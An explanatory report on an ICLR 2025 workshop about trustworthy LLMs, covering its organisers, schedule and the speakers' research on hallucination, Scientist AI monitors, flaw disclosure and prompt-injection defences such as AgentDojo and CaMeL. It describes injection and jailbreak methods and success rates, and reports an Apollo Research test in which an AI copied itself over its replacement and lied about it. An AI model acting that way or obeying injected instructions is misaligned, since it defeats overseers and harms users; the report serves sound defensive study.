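# The ICLR 2025 workshop on building trust in large language models: organisers, invited talks and papers

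## How the workshop was planned, and who was to speak

"Building Trust in LLMs and LLM Applications: From Guardrails to Explainability to Regulation" was a one-day research workshop on how to make large language models trustworthy in everyday use. A large language model, or LLM, is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Given the words "the capital of France is", it assigns a high probability to "Paris". Chatbots and a growing number of other products run on such models. The workshop took place in Singapore on Monday 28 April 2025, in Hall 4 #6, as part of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

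ICLR is one of the main yearly conferences on deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that uses many-layered neural networks. Academic and industrial researchers make up much of its audience, but entrepreneurs, engineers and students also attend. The 2025 conference, the thirteenth, ran from 24 to 28 April according to AIhub's *#ICLR2025 social media round-up* (2025), so the workshop fell on the last day.

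Researchers present finished papers at the main conference. Workshops are more informal, and ICLR's *Call for Workshops* describes them as a place for "works in progress and future directions". Each lasts one day. A team of researchers proposes the topic, invites the speakers and selects the papers, and the conference provides the room.

Teams had to submit workshop proposals by 20 October 2024, and decisions were due on 2 December. Sui, Alquier and colleagues accepted 40 of 122 proposals, according to their *Workshops at ICLR 2025*, compared with 20 of 103 the year before. The acceptance rate rose from about one in five to one in three, mainly because the chairs had obtained more space. Ninety-six reviewers wrote 512 reviews, at least three for every proposal. When choosing among the best-ranked proposals, the chairs tried to avoid having the same speakers and organisers in several workshops,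 and they wanted research centres in the Asia-Pacific region to be well represented. Along with the trust workshop, they accepted others on closely related subjects, including one on uncertainty and hallucination and another on verifying AI systems.

Seven people organised the workshop. Micah Goldblum was at Columbia University, Bang An at the University of Maryland, and Martin Pawelczyk and Himabindu Lakkaraju at Harvard. Ramasuri Narayanam, Soumyabrata Pal and Shiv Kumar Saini worked for the software company Adobe. *Guidance for ICLR Workshop Proposals 2025*, by Dieng, Oala and colleagues, barred organisers from giving talks at their own workshop and allowed them only to introduce it or moderate a panel. Organisers could still be authors, and Goldblum, An and Lakkaraju are each named on an accepted paper. To address this conflict of interest, the guidance barred organisers, at a minimum,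 from assessing submissions by anyone at their own institution.

### The case for the workshop

The organisers explained their reasons for ICLR's workshop *Building Trust in LLMs and LLM Applications* on its website. LLMs were turning from standalone tools into components of products with millions of users, where they had to handle private data, legal requirements and changing interactions with users. The organisers wrote that such complex applications "amplify the potential of LLMs to violate the trust of humans".

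They gave no example, but one would be a travel company's booking assistant built on an LLM. The model alone can mislead a customer about a visa rule. Once the company connects it to customer records, it can also reveal one customer's passport number to another, and once it can pay for tickets, a mistake costs somebody money. Testing the model alone would miss the last two faults, because they arise from its connections to the records and the payment system.

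The argument is sound but incomplete, because applications can also make a model safer. The travel company can cap the assistant's spending or have staff approve each refund. The finished product may deserve more or less trust than the model inside it, depending on which connections and checks the company adds.

The organisers invited work on eight topics:

- metrics, benchmarks and evaluation of trustworthy LLMs
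- reliability and truthfulness
- explainability and interpretability of a model's responses
- robustness, meaning steady behaviour when inputs are unusual or hostile
- unlearning
- fairness
- guardrails and regulations
- error detection and correction

Regulation is one of the three subjects in the workshop's subtitle, but it appears in only one topic on this list, which it shares with another subject. Most of the other topics are technical research problems.

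### Terms

In the booking assistant example, the *LLM application* is the whole product, which includes the model, the travel company's instructions to it, the flight data, the payment tool and the customers who type into it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also distinguishes the model from the larger system. It describes AI models as the engine, and an AI system as one or more models combined with parts such as a user interface or a content filter.

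An *agent* is an LLM that acts through tools, such as email, a browser or code, over several steps. The assistant is an agent if it searches for flights, compares them, buys one and emails the ticket. The *Singapore Consensus* defines agents more narrowly, requiring that they work with little or no human oversight. An assistant that stops for the customer's approval at every step would hardly qualify.

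A *guardrail* is a check around the model that blocks or changes unwanted inputs, outputs or actions. The spending cap is a guardrail, and so is a filter that blocks questions unrelated to travel.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are easy to confuse, but they differ in who writes the hostile text. In a *jailbreak*, the user writes it to get the model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. A customer might, for instance, ask for bomb-making instructions in the form of a bedtime story. In a *prompt injection*, a third party hides instructions in data that the model will read. A dishonest hotel owner could put an invisible line on the hotel's web page telling any AI system to send the guest's card number to a certain address. When a customer asks the assistant about the hotel, the assistant reads the page and sends the card number. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*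 (2026) explains that prompt injection is hard to defend against because the instructions arrive in outside content that neither the user nor the developer controls.

A *hallucination* is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as a 48-hour refund rule that the travel company never had, and it can occur without an attacker.

Other terms concern the text a model was trained on. *Membership inference* tests whether a given record was in the training data. A former customer could use it to find out whether the company had trained the assistant on her complaint emails. *Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds or uses particular information, such as those emails. Training a new model without them would also work, but would cost far more.

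*Interpretability* is the study of how a model's internal workings lead to its answers. A researcher might look for the internal signal that precedes a refusal. *Explainability*, the word in the workshop's title, overlaps with interpretability but more often refers to explanations that a user or an auditor can follow, such as why an assistant recommended one flight over a cheaper one.

*Flaw disclosure* is an agreed way for outsiders to report faults in an AI system to those who can fix them. Someone who discovers the trick with the hotel page needs to know where to report it, and the report may have to reach the model's developer as well as the travel company. *Scientist AI* is a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio for an AI that explains and predicts the world but has no goals of its own. It could estimate the chance that an airline will cancel a flight without trying to sell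 a ticket.

### The call for papers

Authors had until 13 February 2025 to submit, and the organisers promised decisions by 5 March, the last date ICLR allowed. That left 20 days for reviewing. Final versions were due on 3 April.

The call for papers on the ICLR workshop's website invited long papers, with up to nine pages of main text, and tiny papers, with two to four. References and appendices did not count towards the limits, but reviewers did not have to read them. ICLR had started a separate track for tiny papers in 2023 to attract newcomers and researchers without the resources for a full paper, and in 2025 it moved the track into the workshops. Dieng and colleagues suggested that the format might suit work such as a modest theoretical result, a test of one simple idea or a fresh analysis of someone else's published experiment.

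Review was double-blind, so authors had to remove their names and affiliations, and reviewers stayed anonymous. The workshop was *non-archival*, which means that it accepted and presented papers without publishing them in proceedings. An author could present a paper in Singapore and still publish it at a larger conference. The organisers encouraged this, and said they welcomed papers under review for that year's ICML, a large machine learning conference, or ACL, a large computational linguistics conference. Authors agreed that if their paper was accepted, the original submission and its reviews would become public on OpenReview, the website that handled the reviewing.

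### The announced speakers and the final ones

The organisers listed seven invited speakers as "confirmed" on the ICLR workshop's website. Five worked at universities: Reza Shokri at the National University of Singapore, Sandra Wachter at Oxford, Tom Goldstein at Maryland, Andy Zou at Carnegie Mellon and Yejin Choi at the University of Washington. The other two came from companies: John Dickerson from Arthur AI, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, and Avijit Ghosh from Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models.

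The conference schedule for *Building Trust in LLMs and LLM Applications* has five speakers, and only Shokri is on both lists. The other four are Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Shayne Longpre of MIT, Edoardo Debenedetti of ETH Zurich and Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen. Choi and Goldstein are not among the scheduled speakers, but both co-authored accepted papers.

Neither the workshop's website nor the conference's pages give a reason for the changes. ICLR required only tentative interest from speakers at the proposal stage, so some turnover was to be expected, but six out of seven speakers is a lot for a list the organisers had called confirmed.

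The change matters most for regulation, the last word of the workshop's title. Wachter was the only law scholar among the seven, and nobody with that background replaced her. The organisers had also announced three panelists: Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, Zack Lipton of Carnegie Mellon, and Elham Tabassi of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. Tabassi may have taken part, since the final schedule lists no panelists at all and the page for the ICLR *Panel Discussion* (2025) has a video but no names. But no lawyer, regulator or standards official had a talk of their own in the published programme.

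### The day's timetable

The stored version of the schedule uses US Pacific time, 15 hours behind Singapore, so the workshop appears to begin on Sunday afternoon. Once converted, the times agree with ICLR's local listing, which has the workshop running from 8:50 to 18:00.

| Singapore time | Session |
|---|---|
| 8:50 | Opening remarks |
| 9:00 | Reza Shokri |
| 9:40 | Yoshua Bengio |
| 10:20 | Break |
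| 10:35 | Shayne Longpre |
| 11:15 | First poster session |
| 12:15 | Lunch |
| 13:30 | Edoardo Debenedetti |
| 14:10 | First session of short talks on accepted papers |
| 14:50 | Panel discussion |
| 15:25 | Break |
| 15:40 | Jonas Geiping |
| 16:20 | Second session of short talks on accepted papers |
| 17:00 | Second poster session, until 18:00 |

Each invited speaker had 40 minutes. The organisers' description of the workshop had promised "interactive breakout discussion sessions", but the schedule contains none. Dieng and colleagues had included room for discussion among the criteria for choosing workshops. The time set aside for it was a 35-minute panel and two hours of posters, when visitors could question authors individually.

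The workshop is much better documented on video than in writing. The schedule links to recordings by SlidesLive, a company that films conferences, of the opening remarks, all five invited talks, the panel and both sessions of short talks. ICLR's pages give no titles or abstracts for the invited talks, although the guidance to organisers had recommended publishing titles in advance. The page for Bengio's talk, ICLR's *Invited Talk 2* (2025), has a space for an abstract, but it is empty.

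One attendee published notes, titled *Scientist AI*, that cover only Bengio. They combine three of Bengio's lectures, listing the one at this workshop last, and include material from a second contributor and a few papers that the attendee says Bengio did not mention. The notes are good evidence of what Bengio was telling audiences in that period, but they don't show which points came up in Hall 4. For Shokri, Longpre, Debenedetti and Geiping, the written evidence is their published research, which shows what they had worked on by April 2025 but not how much of it they presented.

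## The morning talks: Shokri, Bengio and Longpre

ICLR published no titles or abstracts for the morning talks, but Bengio and Longpre had each spoken about their current work six days earlier, and Shokri was an author of one of the workshop's papers.

### Reza Shokri

Shokri is known for work on membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) showed in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that an outsider can run this test by sending the model inputs and reading its predictions. Models tend to respond differently to records from their training data, and the team trained a second model to recognise the difference. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, where a person's presence reveals a hospital stay.

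The test is harder to apply to language models, because each prediction depends on the text that comes before it. Shokri worked on this problem with researchers at the browser company Brave. If a passage mentions Harry Potter several times, a model will predict "Potter" after "Harry" even if the passage was not in its training data, so a correct prediction is weak evidence of memorisation. If the passage opens with "Harry" and the model confidently predicts "Potter", that is better evidence, according to Brave's *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs*. The team's method takes this context into account. On a collection of research papers, it detected 32% of the texts in one model's training data, compared with 20% for earlier methods, while wrongly flagging 1% of the other texts.

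Shokri's workshop paper, *On the Role of Prompt Multiplicity in LLM Hallucination Evaluation* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2025), examines how much a model's errors depend on how the question is worded. A fuller version, *Rethinking Hallucinations*, appeared in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference.

A hallucination benchmark usually tests a model once on each question and counts the wrong answers. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) asked each question many times, with small changes to the prompt. For Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, they put the answer options in 20 different orders. For TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions, they put the six worked examples that precede each question in 50 different orders. Neither change altered the wording of the question. They reworded the text, using an automatic paraphrasing tool,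 only where neither method was possible. They tested 16 openly available models on eight benchmarks.

Shuffling the answer options hardly changed the overall scores. Llama2-13B-Chat, a model from Meta, got about 35% of the Med-HALT questions right, with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point across the different orders. But its answer changed under at least one shuffle on about 60% of the questions, with gains on some cancelling losses on others. Llama3-8B-Instruct, a newer model, had almost the same accuracy, so the usual single score would have made the two look equally reliable, but it changed its answer on only 31% of the questions.

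A question counts towards the 60% figure if even one of its 20 answers differs from the rest. The workshop abstract described changes between correct and incorrect answers, but the measure in the later paper also counts a switch from one wrong answer to another. To separate real instability from an occasional slip, Ganesh and colleagues calculated the probability that two randomly chosen versions of a question get the same answer, and called the model consistent on that question if the probability was at least 0.8. A model that gives the same answer 19 times out of 20 scores about 0.9, so it counts as consistent.

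One Med-HALT question concerns a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. Llama3-8B gave different answers depending on the order of the options, while Llama3-8B-Instruct always chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. Asking again might alert a doctor to a problem with the first model, but it would only make the second model's mistake look more certain. Four common methods for detecting hallucinations can also miss consistent mistakes. Ganesh and colleagues found that these methods separated stable answers from unstable ones much better than right answers from wrong ones.

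Letting a model look up documents before answering reduced the errors but made some answers less stable, because a reworded question could bring up different documents. The experiments used only multiple-choice questions, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 30 billion parameters. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. The method still works for those models and is easy to apply, since anyone who runs a benchmark can shuffle the options and run it again.

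### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio won the Turing Award in 2018 and led the *International AI Safety Report*. The attendee's notes, which merge three of his lectures, give the same main argument, experiments and forecast as the transcript of *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025), a talk he gave in Singapore on 22 April. The notes have more detail on training methods, and the transcript has more on politics.

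In the April talk, Bengio said that an AI could do very serious harm on purpose only if it had both the capability and the intention. A single mistake might kill somebody, but getting rid of humanity would take many coordinated actions over a long time. He thought it very unlikely that anyone would stop capabilities from growing, so he proposed that researchers work on intention instead, by building a very capable system that has none.

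Bengio based his warning about unwanted intentions on recent experiments. In one, by the testing organisation Apollo Research, an AI system read in its files that a new version would replace it. It copied itself over the new version and lied when asked what had happened. Such tests show that a model can behave this way in a situation researchers have set up, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. Bengio granted that nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe, but argued that this uncertainty, combined with the extreme harm a catastrophe would cause, was a reason for caution.

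For capability, Bengio relied on a study by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The study rated tasks by how long they take a person, and found that the length of task the best systems could complete had doubled about every seven months for five years. Bengio said that if the trend continued, AI would reach human level around 2030, though he noted that the study covered one family of tasks.

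#### How a Scientist AI would work

Bengio compared training current LLMs to training an actor. The models first learn to imitate people and then to please them, and he thinks they can pick up human goals such as self-preservation along the way. A Scientist AI would be more like a psychologist who hears a job candidate say "I agree with you" and considers whether the candidate really agrees or just wants the job.

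In a November talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) explained how to build this into the training data. Most sentences would be labelled only as something somebody wrote, and a much smaller number, such as proven theorems, would be labelled as true. To explain why somebody wrote a sentence, the system would also have to estimate whether it was true. In a 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Bengio gave the example of people who say that the Earth is flat. However many there are, the best explanation is that they share a false belief, since that also fits the rest of the data about the planet.

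A user could then enter a new statement under the "true" label and receive a probability. The quantity that the system tries to approximate is the Bayesian posterior:

P(Y | X, D)

This is the probability of a statement Y, given its context X and all the training data D. In principle, one calculates it by averaging the predictions of every possible explanation of the data, giving more weight to explanations that are simple and fit the data well. There are far too many explanations to go through, so a neural network would learn to estimate the result.

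The system could serve as a guardrail for an ordinary agent. When the agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that it will cause harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if the estimate is above a limit. Bengio argues that this requires a good understanding of the world but no goals. Of the monitors now in use, he says, small ones may be too weak to catch a clever agent, and strong ones are usually agents themselves and might lie.

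Take the booking assistant again, with invented numbers. A hotel's web page asks for the guest's passport number by email, and the assistant is about to send it. The Scientist AI gives a probability of 0.7 to the explanation that the hotel needs the number for check-in, and 0.3 to the explanation that a fraudster planted the request. If the hotel is honest, the probability of harm is 0.01. If there is a fraudster, it is 0.9. The overall probability of harm is:

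0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.277

With a limit of 0.01, the guardrail blocks the email. The assistant might propose sending only the booking reference, which has a 0.001 probability of causing harm if the hotel is honest and 0.02 if it is not. The overall probability of harm is now 0.0067, so the email goes out. With a limit of 0.001, the guardrail would have blocked this email too. A stricter limit prevents more harm but makes the assistant less useful. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that society should choose the limit, depending on the kind of harm.

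The estimate of 0.277 could be wrong. Bengio therefore wants the system to report its confidence in the estimate, so that the guardrail can also block an action when that confidence is too low.

#### Objections and replies

One objection is that a predictor this good is already close to being an agent, because anyone could ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal and then carry out that action. At the April talk, an audience member asked whether a very intelligent system would naturally turn into an agent. Bengio replied that it would not, unless people decided to use it that way. By 2026 he planned to build an agent from the predictor himself. He told 80,000 Hours that the same network would propose actions and estimate their harm, and that he would train the two functions together so that the first does not learn to exploit mistakes in the second.

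It is harder to rule out that the predictor acquires goals of its own during training. If training rewarded it for the accuracy of its future predictions, it could benefit from making the world easier to predict or persuading people to give it more computing power. Bengio proposes training it only to explain past data, and never adjusting it according to the effects of its answers.

He also argued from probability, using the game Go as an example in the November talk. If one move in 100 is good and a player needs 100 good moves to win, a player who chooses at random has a probability of 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰, of winning. Similarly, Bengio argued, predictors that consistently distort their answers to serve a hidden goal make up a tiny fraction of all possible predictors, so training is very unlikely to produce one by accident.

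This argument is weaker than it looks because training is not a random search. Computers have learned to play Go very well, despite the odds against finding good moves by chance. The argument only works if nothing in the training pushes the system towards having a goal, so it depends almost entirely on the rule about past data. Bengio says he has a mathematical proof that the risk is vanishingly small under certain conditions, but the guarantee requires training a model from scratch. Adapting an existing model would be cheaper but lose the guarantee. When an audience member asked in November what might prove hardest, he said he could not completely rule out that the system's statements would drift from their ordinary meaning.

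Others worry that the approach will come too late. In April 2025 somebody asked Bengio how to convince the leading companies not to develop agents, and he answered, "We're not going to be able to do that." A year later Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked what Bengio's group could do when companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars. Bengio proposed starting with a rough version that companies could add to their existing monitors, even if it did not meet all the conditions of the proof. That might gain time for the full version. He admitted that success was not guaranteed, but said that even a 1% chance of everyone dying was unacceptable, so it would be irrational not to try. This is a good reason to fund the research, but it doesn't make the system more likely to be ready in time.

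Bengio launched LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit doing this work, in June 2025 (Booth, 2025, *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Has a Plan to Make AI More Trustworthy*, TIME). By the time of the 2026 interview, it had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and was negotiating with governments for much more. Bengio thought the $35 million was enough for a proof of concept, after which companies or governments would have to pay for a full-sized system. A Scientist AI as capable as the agent it monitors would roughly double the cost of training.

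Bengio also gave an invited talk at ICLR 2026. The abstract of his *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI* repeats the proposal for a monitor and adds requirements that should be enough to keep the predictor honest and free of goals. Meeting these requirements would not stop people from misusing the system. He told 80,000 Hours that he had come to think a small group using AI to seize power was probably more likely than AI escaping human control.

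### Shayne Longpre

Bengio wants to prevent dangerous actions. Longpre, a PhD student at MIT, was working on what to do when outsiders find a fault in a system already in use. His short talk of 22 April has the same title and argument as a paper first released in March 2025.

Companies test their own models, but they cannot test everything. In the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre (2025) estimated that about a billion people were using these systems in dozens of languages, and a company's testing team may have no fluent speakers of some of them. Outsiders can bring those languages, along with medical or legal knowledge, and they are more independent. But when they find a flaw, they often don't know where to report it. Some keep it to themselves, some email a single company, and others post it on social media to claim the discovery first.

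Ordinary software has had a better system for reporting flaws for years. People who report security holes have legal protection at most large companies, can use platforms that pass on their reports, and can earn money. Google alone paid out $12 million in the year before the talk. Longpre said that people who report most kinds of AI flaw had none of this, although OpenAI and Anthropic had started to offer some rewards.

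The paper has 34 authors, from machine learning, software security, law, social science and policy. They include Avijit Ghosh, whom the workshop's organisers had first announced as a speaker, and Nicholas Carlini, whom they had announced as a panelist. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, make three proposals:

- a standard form for reporting flaws, with rules of engagement for the researchers who look for them
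- disclosure programmes at AI companies that accept many kinds of flaw and give researchers legal protection, known as a safe harbour
- shared channels that pass a report to everyone it affects

In an invented example of how these would work together, a nurse in Manila discovers that a chatbot will explain how to poison someone if she writes the request as a folk song in Tagalog. She fills in the form with the model's name, her exact words and the answer. She also states whether the flaw has already harmed anyone, because that affects how urgently the company must act. The rules set out in advance what she was allowed to test, and because she kept to them, the company has promised not to take legal action against her.

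The company's staff repeat her request and get the same result, then find that the song also works on other companies' models. At present, those companies might first hear of it from social media. With a shared channel, the report would reach all of them, along with businesses that have built products on their models. Longpre named the search service Perplexity and the programming tool Cursor as examples of products that might need such a warning.

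Confirming the flaw could be harder than the example suggests. Ganesh and colleagues found that just changing the order of the options can change a model's answer, so the staff might try the song once, get a refusal and close the case. A useful report would include how many times the nurse tried the song and how often it worked. The shared channel also creates a risk, because a report detailed enough to reproduce a jailbreak also shows people how to use it. The more companies receive the report, the greater the chance that it leaks before they have fixed the problem.

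Longpre's work is the closest of the morning speakers' to the regulation named in the workshop's title, but Longpre and colleagues mostly ask companies and researchers to adopt voluntary conventions from software security. They presented the paper at ICML in July 2025, with a slide that offered a version of the report form to try and asked for feedback. There is no clear public evidence that any company or government has since adopted the whole scheme.

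## The afternoon: Debenedetti, the panel and Geiping

Like the morning talks, Debenedetti's *Invited Talk 4* (2025) and Geiping's *Invited Talk 5* (2025) have no published title or abstract. Each speaker had, however, released a major paper in the three months before the workshop. Debenedetti's paper was about limiting what an agent can do, and Geiping's matters to anyone who hopes to check a model by reading its reasoning.

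### Edoardo Debenedetti

That spring, Debenedetti was publishing on prompt injection against agents. An LLM receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the instructions from the data. Some researchers try to change the model so that it can, as in the workshop paper ASIDE. Debenedetti and his colleagues first built a way to measure the problem, then restricted the system around the model without changing the model itself.

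#### AgentDojo

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, created simulated applications in which an agent handles email, posts messages, books travel and makes bank payments. A *user task* is something the user wants, such as paying the bill in a certain file. An *injection task* is something an attacker wants, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The attacker's instruction sits where the agent will come across it during its work, for instance in the bill itself. The team paired every user task with every injection task in the same environment, which gave 629 test cases:

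| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Ordinary program code does the scoring, by checking what the agent has changed in the simulated applications. The team avoided using an LLM as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge as well. There are three scores:

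- *benign utility*, the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it
- *utility under attack*, the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task without any harmful side effects
- *targeted attack success rate*, the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is met

A security score alone would be misleading, because an agent that stops work at the first suspicious sentence is secure but leaves the bill unpaid. An agent that pays the bill but also empties the account fails on both security and usefulness.

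In 2024, even the best models completed fewer than 66% of the user tasks when they were not under attack. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even after accepting it. The main attack was a fake message telling the agent to do another task first. It succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o about 46% of the time, but only 24% of the time when the message addressed the model as Claude.

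In one simple defence that worked well, the model chose the tools it needed before reading any outside data and lost access to the others, so an agent asked to summarise emails could not send any. This reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%. But in 17% of the test cases, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attacker's, as when an agent needs a tool that transfers money to pay a bill.

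#### CaMeL

CaMeL addresses this gap by controlling both the choice of tools and the data that goes into each one. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich released it in March 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. The system builds on a 2023 design by the programmer Simon Willison. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains it with the request "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting". Bob's email address and the document's name are both in the meeting notes.

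The first of two LLMs sees only the user's request. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted version of the language Python, roughly like this:

```
notes = find_latest_meeting_notes()
name = ask_second_model("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address = ask_second_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
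```

A program called an interpreter then carries out the plan line by line. When it needs information from the notes, it passes them to the second LLM, which has no tools and can only return a value in the required format, such as an email address. The interpreter labels each value with its source and who may read it. The address came from the notes, so it counts as untrusted.

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy, a rule about which values may go into that tool. For example, anyone may look up notes, but an email may go out automatically only if the recipient is on a list of trusted contacts.

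If an attacker has edited the notes to give their own address as Bob's new one, the second model may return that address. Willison's 2023 design would then send the document to the attacker, because it protected the plan but not the data. In CaMeL, the attacker's address is not on the list, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user to approve it.

This protection does not depend on how persuasive the attacker's text is, because the planning model never reads it and the interpreter applies the same policy whatever the second model returns. Bengio's proposed guardrail also checks actions in advance, but it estimates a probability of harm, whereas CaMeL follows fixed rules. Willison prefers rules because an attacker can keep trying until one attack gets past a filter that catches 99% of them.

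At the time of the workshop, CaMeL was reported to complete 67% of AgentDojo's tasks, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) also cites this figure. A later version of the CaMeL paper gives 77% "with provable security", compared with 84% for an undefended system. "Provable" here means that the guarantee follows from the way the system is built. Tallam and Miller point out that nobody had formally verified the interpreter and policies, and they recommend doing so with proof-checking software.

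#### What CaMeL does not prevent

Somebody has to write and update the policies. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, warn that an organisation with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicate or inconsistent rules. A strict policy also produces false alarms. If Bob really has changed his address, the interpreter will still stop the email and ask the user. After enough harmless requests like this, people start to approve them without reading them. Tallam and Miller suggest letting the agent read low-risk data freely and keeping the strictest checks for actions such as payments and outgoing emails.

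False content is harder to deal with. The attacker could leave Bob's address alone and change the name of the document in the notes, so that Bob receives the salary list instead of the agenda. A rule about recipients would allow this, but a rule about who may read the salary list would stop it unless Bob has permission to read both files. Debenedetti and colleagues had described a similar problem in the AgentDojo paper, where the agent still does what the user asked but uses bad information, such as text in a hotel listing that makes it recommend that hotel every time.

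CaMeL also trusts the user's request, so it offers little protection to someone who has been tricked into pasting an attacker's text. Information can also leak indirectly. Tallam and Miller give the example of a program that takes a secret number and contacts a website that many times. Anyone who can count the visits learns the number, even though the program never sends it.

Some useful tasks don't fit the design, because the user wants the agent to follow instructions in outside data, such as the steps in a colleague's email. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) uses alongside AgentDojo, includes helpful instructions from third parties. A planning model that never reads them would struggle to act on them. In June 2025 Debenedetti and 13 co-authors accepted this trade-off in a set of design patterns for safer agents. According to the abstract, which Willison reproduced, the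 patterns deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

#### Prompt injection in 2026

For *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll*, Jagielski (2025) asked more than 20 researchers for the worst outcome they expected from prompt injection that year. Most answers involved malicious code or stolen data, and Debenedetti named both. Jagielski remembered only Debenedetti mentioning defences.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL by checking the whole plan before the agent uses any tool. The paper's examples involve a security team whose agent needs approval to disconnect a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after a long and expensive investigation. CaMeLoT detects it at the start and sends the planning model a description of what would go wrong, so that the model can add the missing step. It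 can also enforce rules about the whole task, such as requiring the agent to close every ticket it opens. Because it simplifies loops in the plan, it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

Companies have adopted the broader idea of limiting the damage an injection can do. The payment company Stripe controls where its agents can send data and has people confirm some actions, according to *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta*, a conference talk from April 2026. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Köpf, 2025) presents work at Microsoft on tracking data through an agent to get firm guarantees. It is unclear whether any widely used product runs the complete CaMeL design.

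The models themselves have become more resistant, but the results depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

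If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, ten attempts would give a more than 85% chance of at least one success. The actual figure was below 85% even after 200 attempts, which suggests that attacks succeeded easily in some test situations and almost always failed in others. An attacker who can choose the situation will do better than the average implies.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The same month, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem", according to Poireault (2026) in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*. Training agents on more attacks can make them easier to hijack, as Zorz (2026) reported in November in *Your AI red team may be finding the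 same prompt injection*. A large collection of attacks may contain many copies of the same one.

Florian Tramèr, a co-author of AgentDojo and CaMeL, told Schmidt Sciences for *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* that models had become quite a bit better at separating instructions from data but were still "very, very far from being reliable". The test results support his view, at least for agents that operate a screen, and are a good reason to keep limits outside the model.

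### The panel

No written source confirms who took part in the panel or what they discussed. Of the three announced panelists, Carlini was probably at the conference, because Carlini answered Jagielski's poll. The poll lists Carlini's employer as Anthropic, while the workshop's website listed Google DeepMind. Carlini had also written papers with Debenedetti, including one for that year's ICLR, according to ML Anthology's *Debenedetti, Edoardo*. The only evidence that Tabassi and Lipton took part is the original announcement.

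### Jonas Geiping

Geiping leads a research group in Tübingen that works on the safety and efficiency of machine learning. In late 2024 he gave a talk at NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, called *When do adversarial attacks against language models matter?* Researchers can make models misbehave in many ways that do little harm. Someone who tricks a chatbot into printing an insult may harm only themselves, but the same weakness in an agent that can spend money could harm someone else. In a 2024 podcast, Charrington's *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything with Jonas Geiping*, Geiping had discussed the risk of agents that act in the real world.

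His main paper of early 2025 was about efficiency. An ordinary LLM passes text through a fixed stack of layers once for each word or part of a word that it produces. To spend more computation on a hard problem, most reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model that can repeat some of its layers instead:

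e = P(x)

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, 2, …, r

p = C(sᵣ)

Two layers, P, turn the text so far, x, into numbers, e. A block of four layers, R, then updates an internal state, s, which starts as random values. The block runs r times and receives e on each pass, so the original text keeps influencing the result. Two final layers, C, turn the last state into probabilities, p, for what comes next. The model has eight layers, but with 32 repetitions the text passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. During training, the team varied the number of repetitions at random around an average of 32 so that users could choose the number later.

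The finished model had 3.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it scored 0% with one pass through the block and 42% with 32 passes. This comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the team had trained the model to rely on repetition. A version they trained to always use a single pass scored about 2%, compared with 10% for the repeating model at the same early stage of training. The models could also write out their working in these tests, so the repetition added to written reasoning rather than replacing it.

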